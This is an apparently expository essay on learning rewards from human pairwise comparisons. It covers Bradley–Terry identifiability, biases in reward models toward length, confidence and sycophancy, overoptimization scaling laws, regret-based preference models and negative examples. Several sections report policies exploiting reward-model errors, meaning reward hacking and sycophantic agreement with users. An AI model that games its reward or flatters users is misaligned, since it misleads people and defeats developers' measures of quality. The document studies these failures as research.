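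With unlimited and sufficiently varied data, these comparisons determine the total but not the individual goals. Suppose there are three goals, and one option is 3 points better than another on the first goal and equal on the rest. If it were instead 1 point worse on the first goal and 2 points better on each of the others, the total and the spread would be the same. We could redefine the goals this way throughout the dataset without changing the probability of any label. With two goals, the same redefinition swaps them, and the labels still don't show which one is safety. This doesn't affect a policy that maximises the total, but a developer who wants to guarantee a minimum level of safety needs information that these comparisons don't provide.

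### Measuring a gap by disagreement

The comparisons between B and C gave a gap of 2 because 12 of the 100 people disagreed with the rest. The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one answer is only from this kind of disagreement.

| Share preferring the better answer | Gap in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | No finite value |

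If all 100 people prefer B, the total loss is about 0.67 at a gap of 5 and 0.005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. This is why, as *ResponseRank* notes, the classical theory requires finite data to contain a chain of wins in each direction between every two answers, rather than just a chain of comparisons.

Regularisation, which penalises extreme values, gives a finite gap, but its size then depends on the penalty and the number of labels. Suppose we add 0.05Δ² to the loss. The loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1.6 with a single label in favour of B and about 5.2 with 100 unanimous labels, even though B is the same answer in both cases.

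Most real pairs have only one label and are therefore unanimous. The network cannot widen the reward gap in each pair independently, because it uses the same function for all of them and people will have made opposite choices on some similar pairs. Developers also limit training, most commonly to a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting (Lambert, *Reward Modeling*). The fitted gap between B and C therefore depends on how much people disagreed about pairs that the network treats as similar, and on when the developer stopped training.

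Large gaps are especially hard to measure. The gap grows by 0.04 if the share of people preferring B rises from 50% to 51%, but by 0.7 if it rises from 98% to 99%. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound that reflects this and conclude that people should compare answers fairly close in quality.

Their experiments seem to point the other way. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, comparing answers to the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model. The problem was smaller when they paired the best answer with the worst. I don't think these findings conflict. Labels on close pairs help estimate the size of the gap between two answers, but they are nearly random as evidence of which is better, and the experiments only tested whether the reward model ranked answers well.

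### Whether the right order is enough

If gaps are this hard to measure, it would be convenient not to need them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for optimisation only has to put answers in the right order. For any two prompt–response pairs with true rewards r₁ and r₂, the learned rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂ should satisfy

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

The learned reward may stretch or squeeze the true reward, as long as it never reverses the order of two answers. The model's predicted probabilities for people's choices may then be quite wrong, but its top-scoring answer is still the best one.

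They use this argument to justify a simpler training method that splits each comparison into two separate examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost", and fits an ordinary classifier to them. The classifier's log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

A classifier can give an answer a 70% chance of winning, whereas a rule has to accept or reject it. This approach therefore avoids the problem in the Berlin Wall example, where reading a comparison as a pair of labels eliminated the correct rule. Among answers to one prompt whose opponents come from the same source, better answers win more often, so their win probabilities preserve the order of quality. They may not preserve it across prompts, because a mediocre answer wins often if the other answers to its prompt are terrible.

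Across more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In each run, the reward model being tested picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model that had supplied the labels judged the choice. This is a fair test of ordering, but picking the best answer doesn't use the gaps between scores, so the results are no evidence that wrong gaps are harmless elsewhere.

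In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they are not harmless. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

If β = 1 and the starting policy is equally likely to give B and C, a reward gap of 2 leads to a policy that gives B 88% of the time. Doubling the gap raises this to 98%, although the ranking of B and C stays the same.

Gaps between scores also matter when training can't fully determine which answer a policy gives. Suppose training can produce either a cautious policy that always gives A, or an ambitious one that gives B half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C score 2, 3 and 0, the cautious policy has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Raising B's score to 10 leaves the order of the answers unchanged but gives the ambitious policy the higher average, 5 against 2, so choosing between the policies requires deciding how much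 better B is.

### The case for asking how much

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes a similar argument about prompts. A single model has to answer all of them, and improving its answers to some may worsen its answers to others. In the paper's example, the first model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the second improves spelling and style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall.

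An algorithm that sees only which of two answers is better provably cannot always choose the best available model. Two developers could rank the answers to every prompt identically while one cares mostly about a medical prompt and the other mostly about a style prompt. They would supply the same comparisons, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, even when a different model is best for each.

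These trade-offs seem to occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Training therefore improved the fit on some prompts at the expense of others, though a higher loss on an example doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that disagreement, which the Bradley–Terry model relies on, doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everybody prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everybody prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both pairs get a very large reward gap, although the second improvement matters enormously more. I find this convincing. A gap of 2 in a fitted reward model reflects how reliably people choose one answer, which is at best loosely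 connected with how much they care.

One alternative is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. A reward model then learns to match the gap between the two answers' rewards to this amount. Money has the advantage that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making an ordinary comparison.

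Whitfill and Slocum predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error when they trained on these amounts than when they trained on plain comparisons. They also report better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. The lower error shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal that Bradley–Terry gaps don't capture. It doesn't show that the amounts are a good measure of importance, since the test used the same kind of amounts as the training data and the payments were hypothetical.

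Asking people how much they prefer one answer to another still doesn't determine the free constants in the reward. Someone who would pay $5 to replace C with B may think both answers are fine or both are useless.

### What each kind of evidence leaves undecided

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare demonstrations with pairwise preferences within one framework. They ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, so that no learner could tell them apart even with unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the learner assumes.

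In tasks with several steps, the reward is ambiguous in two further ways. Credit can move between steps, so an assistant that looks something up and then answers could get 2 points for the answer, or 1 point for the search and 1 for the answer. The exact amounts depend on how much less a later reward counts. Reward can also move between the chance outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same.

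The table gives their results and the consequences for single answers. The last column assumes that people compare every pair of answers to the same prompt, but never answers to different prompts.

| Evidence | Undecided in tasks with several steps | Undecided for single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that include every best action | Anything that leaves the best actions the same | The order of all the other answers, and the size of every gap |
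| Noisily rational demonstrations | The division of credit between steps, and of reward between chance outcomes | One constant per prompt |
| Noiseless comparisons | At least the division of credit between steps and the overall scale | One constant per prompt, and the size of every gap |
| Noisy comparisons | The division of credit between steps | One constant per prompt |

All four also leave open the reward for anything that can never happen in the task. The "noisy" rows assume people follow the exponential formula and that we know their noise level. Skalse and colleagues let people compare behaviour from different starting points, so their result for noisy comparisons leaves one constant undetermined for the whole task, whereas the last column has one for each prompt.

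Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons determine more than perfect ones because errors become rarer as the gap between two answers grows, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Noise that doesn't vary with the gap can't reveal it. Suppose a labeller picks the worse answer 12% of the time however large the difference is. If B is better than A and A is better than C, then B beats A, A beats C, and B beats C, each 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, an 88% win rate implies a gap of 2, so the gap between B and C should be 4 and B should beat C 98% of the time. This labeller's choices reveal only the order of the answers, and they don't support any gap sizes a reward model infers from them. What a reward model can learn about gaps therefore depends on whether real raters behave more like the formula or more like this labeller.

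How reward is divided between chance outcomes matters if the environment changes. Suppose an assistant runs a command that succeeds nine times out of ten. A reward of 1 for success and −9 for failure averages 0, the same as a reward of 0 for both, so no demonstration in that environment can distinguish the two rewards. On a less reliable computer, where the command fails half the time, the first reward averages −4 and the second still averages 0. One human comparison of a successful run with a failed one is enough to distinguish them.

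For single answers, noisily rational demonstrations and noisy comparisons are equally informative if data is unlimited, as the table shows. They differ when data is limited. In the earlier example with rewards of 5, 1 and 0, ranking the two bad answers took about 4,100 demonstrations or 100 comparisons.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Optimal demonstrations leave the most undetermined, but they are enough for finding the best policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons may not be enough, because when outcomes depend on chance, the policy must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

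### Comparisons as estimates of a distribution

The similarity between those two rows has a simple explanation. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a labeller has an implicit preference distribution p\*, which gives each answer a probability. Faced with two answers, the labeller chooses B over C with probability

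p\*(B) / ( p\*(B) + p\*(C) ).

This is the tournament formula with probabilities as strengths. The paper proves that if every pair of answers has some chance of coming up, the ordinary reward-model loss is lowest when eʳ is proportional to p\*, which means the reward is log p\* plus a constant. Fitting a reward model to comparisons therefore estimates a probability distribution, which statisticians call density estimation.

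Suppose B, A, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the theorem with an artificial labeller whose preferences formed two humps on a line. They drew about 33,000 pairs of points evenly from the whole line, simulated the labeller's choices, and trained a small network on them. The network's exponentiated scores closely reproduced both humps.

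With β = 1, the noisily rational demonstrator from the section on inverse reinforcement learning writes answers with these probabilities. Under these assumptions, a demonstration is a sample from p\*, and a comparison is evidence about the ratio of the probabilities p\* gives to two answers. The compared answers don't have to come from p\*.

This view also explains how DPO can do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives

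r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO puts this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant is hard to compute because it involves a sum over every possible answer. DPO is practical because comparisons within a prompt don't depend on the constant, though the same ambiguity makes the reward unreliable for filtering.

A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so treating the reward as a log-probability removes the free constant. But this doesn't show whether any answer is good enough, because the probabilities add up to 1 even when every possible answer to a prompt is terrible.

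It can also matter whether a developer samples from p\* or looks for its highest point. Suppose the long answer to the Berlin Wall question has 1,000 wordings, the short answer has only one, and people like all 1,001 equally. Each long wording would win half its comparisons with the short answer, but a policy that sampled from p\* would give a long answer more than 99.9% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that whether people choose in this way at all is an empirical question, and that a wrong assumption can produce a badly tuned policy.

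## How rewards learned from comparisons go wrong

A reward model can recover people's preferences from noisy comparisons if the data connect every pair of answers and people choose the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and the better answer in a pair often differs from the worse one in several ways. People may also judge by standards that the Bradley–Terry model leaves out.

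### Two differences in one pair

Suppose a labeller prefers B, the long right answer about the Berlin Wall, to D, the short wrong one. This eliminates only "anything" from the five candidate rules. Accuracy and length are confounded here because they vary together, so the label can't show which one mattered. If the labeller also prefers A, the short right answer, to C, the long wrong one, only "accurate" remains.

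A real reward model gives each feature a weight instead of choosing one rule. Suppose a correct year adds *a* to the score and length adds *b*. If 88% of people prefer B to D, *a* + *b* must be about 2 under the Bradley–Terry model, but any way of dividing that total between *a* and *b* fits the preference equally well.

| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on length (b) | Predicted share preferring B to D | Predicted share preferring A to C |
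|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

More comparisons of B with D would measure the sum more precisely but would not determine how it is divided between the weights. Regularisation that penalises the squares of the weights would favour the even split, which would give the long wrong answer exactly the same score as the short right one.

Confounding in real data is usually partial, so more comparisons usually help. If the more accurate answer is the shorter one in 5 of every 100 pairs, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains 500 such cases, which is enough to estimate fairly well how much accuracy and length each affect labellers' choices. This only helps if the labels on those 500 pairs reflect what people want. If labellers choose the longer answer because its length impresses them, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons will still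 reward length.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example of choices that favour an unwanted feature. The paper fits a reward with named features to choices made by Gemma, a Google language model, when guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The paper therefore forbids positive weights on features the developer considers bad. This is sensible, but the information about which features are bad comes from the developer, not from the comparisons.

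### What current reward models favour

To find out which features a reward model relies on, researchers change one feature of an answer and try to keep the rest fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, they generated a right answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the right answer, which averaged 477 words to the original's 171. A model that rewards correctness regardless of length should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the right answer is used.

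An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling the original right answers from wrong ones, but it usually preferred wordy versions of the right answers to the wrong ones. It had learned to reward something close to length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and preferred some concise wrong answers to wordy right ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

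All five models also gave hedged answers lower scores. When Fein and colleagues began the right answer with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one is less misleading.

The same team then tested whether models would agree with the user. They kept only questions on which a model scored the right answer highest, and added a suggested answer to the user's message. An ideal model would agree with every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

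| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

In nearly a quarter of cases, even the best of these models no longer ranked its original top answer first. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different test, which scored 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each prompt that contained a misconception. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on a significant share of the prompts.

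These tests use questions with known answers. For open-ended questions, people have to judge whether a feature makes an answer better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people compared the two versions in each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

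On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness the figure was above 50%, so tossing a coin would have matched people better. But a strong preference isn't always a mistake. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time and yet disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. (With 100 pairs per feature, each of these figures could easily be off by several points.)

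Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in the data that all four of their reward models had trained on. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may exist only because people who know a subject use its vocabulary. Across the five features in the rewritten pairs, people's choices correlated weakly and negatively with the feature (−0.12 on average), while the models' choices correlated positively and more strongly (+0.36). The models had apparently learned to reward features that people tolerated, or liked only for what usually accompanied them.

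Planting a confound in the training data gives more direct evidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset. A standard Bradley–Terry model was generally less accurate on natural examples than two models designed to resist such shortcuts, especially when the contamination was heavy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an experiment that tied the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct answers. A policy trained by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers tended to produce the phrase before any reward model was involved, so switching from comparisons to demonstrations wouldn't have removed the confound.

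Replacing human labellers with language models doesn't look promising either. In the rewriting experiment, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

### Correcting one feature at a time

A developer who knows about a confound can add training pairs that counter it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. In the Berlin Wall example, this turns "A is better than D" into "A is better than C".

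After further training on such pairs, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. In both cases, the original models' preference for the feature was no stronger than people's. The added pairs included the feature only in losing answers, so training on them lowered its weight whether or not it had been too high.

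Fein and colleagues tried editing the reward model. They averaged its internal activations separately over answers with and without a feature, treated the difference as the direction that encodes the feature, and deleted that direction. This reduced the biases on length, hedging and the order of options while lowering accuracy on a standard benchmark by at most 0.8 points. But the answers improved only slightly. When the length-corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The team couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without losing useful agreement or causing other problems, presumably because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

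Removing one shortcut can also lead the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, while multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Some of the effect may be more direct, since hedges add tokens and the penalty discourages them.

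Developers usually check such corrections on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or lowered the true quality of the policy's answers, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The policy will produce different answers after training, which the score doesn't cover. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or using that reward to select answers, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

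### Answers that nobody compared

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the kinds of answer the policy will later produce. Suppose an answer E to the Berlin Wall question consists of "1989" repeated two hundred times, and the starting policy would give E once in a million attempts. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons contains 60,000 answers, so there is a 94% chance that E isn't among them.

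The reward model will still give E a score, by extrapolating from ordinary answers. Suppose it has learned that mentioning the right year is good, and gives E a score of 20 when ordinary good answers score 2. The best KL-penalised policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then normalises. If E starts at one in a million and β = 1, this policy would give E 98.5% of the time. An answer with that starting probability becomes more likely than all the others combined once its score is more than log(1,000,000) × β, or about 14β, above theirs. The KL penalty therefore protects the policy only from scoring errors smaller than this.

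Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of failure systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Consulting people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

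The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when the proxy picked the best of n answers, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. Here α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β (unrelated to the KL penalty's β) how quickly the errors catch up with it.

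For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of 148 gains the maximum of 1, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted after all the results were in.

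Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. When answers are chosen for their proxy score, half the gain in that score is then noise and half is a real gain in the gold score, so the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something else is going wrong. Answers like E would explain the decline, since the proxy makes large errors on them and training steers the policy towards them.

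Proxies that were larger or trained on more data reached higher gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Increasing the KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

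### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ, and assume that only a fraction p of all answers suit any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of the rest. The best it can do is to pick the best answer it has information about, and the highest of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The gain over the starting policy therefore can't exceed

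σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

Suppose p is 1% and K is large. With 10,000 comparisons the ceiling is about 3.3σ, and with a million it is about 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. The formula also suggests limiting optimisation so that K does not grow much beyond log(pM), since a larger K brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

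This model is pessimistic in that comparing two answers reveals nothing about similar ones, but its prediction matched experiments quite well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits are strong evidence that returns diminish fast, but much weaker evidence about which logarithmic curve is right. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a sample of 8,192 per prompt from the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning can reach far rarer answers.

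Comparing more ordinary answers improves coverage, but very slowly. Comparing the policy's latest answers is much more efficient. Once the policy gives E 98.5% of the time, almost every new pair contains it, and labellers can reject it. Christiano and colleagues relied on this when they kept collecting comparisons during training, and regular refitting fixed PARED's length shortcut in a similar way. However, each round catches only errors the policy has already found, and the refitted model will have others. Aouad and colleagues leave the theory of collecting comparisons adaptively to future work.

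Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Jacob Eisenstein and others, who concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. This is unsurprising, because models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. If every model has learned to reward mentions of 1989, their scores for E will agree and the ensemble will not flag it.

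Using a larger reward model also reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Two Skywork models built on Qwen were trained with the same procedure, and the larger agreed with wrong suggestions 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the smaller. But AllenAI's model, which is as large as the larger Skywork model, agreed 58.3% of the time, so size matters less than how developers train the model.

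### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Even with perfect coverage, a reward model can learn the wrong reward if its training relies on a wrong assumption about how people choose. Most methods assume that people comparing clips of behaviour prefer the one that collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In one of its examples, a car speeds towards a wall but the clip ends before the crash, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip collects more reward because it ends before the car loses anything, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

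Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V\*(s) is the highest total reward available from situation s, and actions have predictable results, then

regret = V\*(start) − ( reward during the clip + V\*(end) ).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. A clip in which it takes two steps towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip in which it takes two steps away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. A logistic model based on regret predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

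If people do judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips are enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The proof uses the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The top-ranked clips therefore show all the best actions, even if the labels contain no noise.

The usual model offers no such guarantee. Adding 2 points per step to the robot's reward raises the totals of equally long clips by the same amount, so no comparison between them changes. But the robot now gains a point per step instead of losing one, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined is harmless when a policy gives one answer to each prompt, but it can reverse the objective when the policy controls how long a task lasts.

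To test how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a grid, with the rewards described in dollars. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had shown that they understood the game. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the usual model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to a person's actual choice was 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model is better, but neither predicts people's choices well, and this was one simple game whose rewards the volunteers knew. Both models led to near-optimal policies when there was plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often when there was less.

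A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), helps explain why the usual model works as well as it does. It considers a developer who assumes that people judge by reward when they actually judge by regret. The learned function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each situation and below 0 for every other action. If the learned function matches it exactly, using that function as a reward does no harm, because the highest possible total is 0 and a policy can reach that total only by always acting optimally.

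If small errors in a learned advantage function give the best action at each point on some loop a score slightly above 0, a policy trained on those scores as rewards can collect more by going round the loop forever than by finishing the task. Advantages also depend on the environment in which people judged the behaviour. For example, a detour has high regret while a shortcut is open, and a function that learned to penalise the detour will still do so after the shortcut closes.

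More comparisons would reduce the small errors, but the model would still learn an advantage instead of a reward. Fitting the same comparisons with the right formula would produce a reward. The two formulas make identical predictions for two complete answers to the same prompt, so the choice between them matters mainly for long conversations and systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

### Raters who want different things

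A reward model is also trained as if its input contained everything behind a person's judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls anything missing "hidden context". The most obvious case is a dataset that pools judgements from people with different aims.

Suppose 70% of labellers want a quick fact about the Berlin Wall and slightly prefer A, a short correct answer, to B, a long one. The other 30% are writing essays and find A almost useless.

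| Group | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fact (70%) | +2 | 88% |
| Essay (30%) | −6 | 0.2% |
| Reward model fitted to both | +0.48 | 62% |

Nobody holds the pooled view that A is slightly better than B. It isn't the average of their views either. The average gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, which favours B. The pooled comparisons favour A because each person gets one vote per pair, and the essay writers' choices can't show that they care three times as much. (The average itself assumes that the two groups' scores are on the same scale, which is debatable.)

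More comparisons of A with B would only confirm the 0.48. A single group of people who all thought A slightly better would produce the same labels. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors is ambiguous in the same way, because they may have found many pairs close in quality or may have wanted different things from an answer.

Pooling comparisons from labellers who disagree is sometimes harmless. Suppose half the labellers score answer A at 4 and answer B at 0, and the other half do the reverse. If everyone gives 3 to an answer of medium length, that answer wins 61% of its comparisons with either A or B. The reward model therefore ranks it first, which is a reasonable compromise even though no labeller scores it highest.

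*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can indicate to a developer that hidden context is present, and the policy can then avoid answers that some people would score very low. But to serve both groups in the table, the policy would have to infer which group the user belongs to. It can learn to do this only if developers record what each labeller wanted and the prompt contains some sign of what the user wants.

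## What negative examples add

A comparison shows that one answer is worse than another, but not that it is bad. A negative example is a response that somebody has labelled as bad, so it eliminates every candidate rule that accepts it. In learning theory, labelled negatives make it possible to detect bad answers for any countable list of candidate rules, but only if somebody eventually labels every possible response. Developers can label very few, so their choice of which ones to label matters a great deal.

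### Near misses

If a labeller accepts A, the short right answer about the Berlin Wall, three of the five rules fit that label: "accurate", "accurate or long" and "anything". If the labeller then rejects C, the long wrong answer, only "accurate" still fits. If the labeller rejects D, the short wrong answer, instead of C, both "accurate" and "accurate or long" still fit, because D is neither accurate nor long.

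C is a more useful negative example than D because more of the remaining rules wrongly accept it. Rejecting a string of random letters would be even less useful than rejecting D, because it would eliminate the rule "accept anything", which pretraining already makes unlikely.

Randomly chosen negatives are therefore inefficient. Suppose 5% of the wrong answers a labeller sees are like C and the rest are like D. The labeller would have to reject 59 wrong answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one like C.

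A near miss is a negative example that differs from a good one in a single respect that matters. C is a near miss of B, the long right answer, because only the year is wrong. D is not a near miss because it is also short, so comparing it with B eliminated fewer rules. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trace the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*.

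A negative example isn't always the more useful one just because it is close to a good answer. D is a near miss of A, since both are short and only the year differs, but D was the less useful negative once the labeller had accepted A. It shows that a short answer needs the right year, but a long answer might still be acceptable without it. A developer needs near misses of several different kinds of good answer to find the limits of a concept.

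### Robots that rarely fail on camera

Robotics is the clearest test of what happens when negative examples are scarce. Bad text is easy to generate, but robot failures take time to produce and can cause damage. Researchers also collect most robot data for imitation, so they filter out the failures that do occur.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score a robot's behaviour in a video, moment by moment, against a written instruction. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and from altered copies of them that stood in for failures. Dopamine is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) fine-tuned to estimate progress. GVL has no special training and prompts GPT-5 to analyse and score the video.

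The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people run control policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores, the team checked whether the reward model's total put them in the same order, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

The reward models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs when the robot only had to pick something up and put it somewhere. Agreement fell to the low or mid-60% range for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for tasks that used tools, such as erasing a whiteboard.

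They also rewarded failures that people could easily see. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate it was pouring them onto, and the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

Tian and colleagues think the models give too much weight to signs of progress, such as the lid getting closer to the table. In a dataset of successes, visible progress is confounded with good execution because the two nearly always occur together.

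The drop in agreement on harder tasks doesn't prove that a lack of negatives is responsible, since those tasks are also harder to see and judge. The team therefore added failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining it, and measured the change:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and videos of failures | About 8% better on simple tasks, such as picking and placing |
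| Descriptions, videos and a score for each moment | About 10% better even on tool use and pouring |

The moment-by-moment scores came from GVL. The team had it score each pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that matched a person's ranking of the pair, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the negative example. The best result therefore combined negative examples with information from pairwise comparisons.

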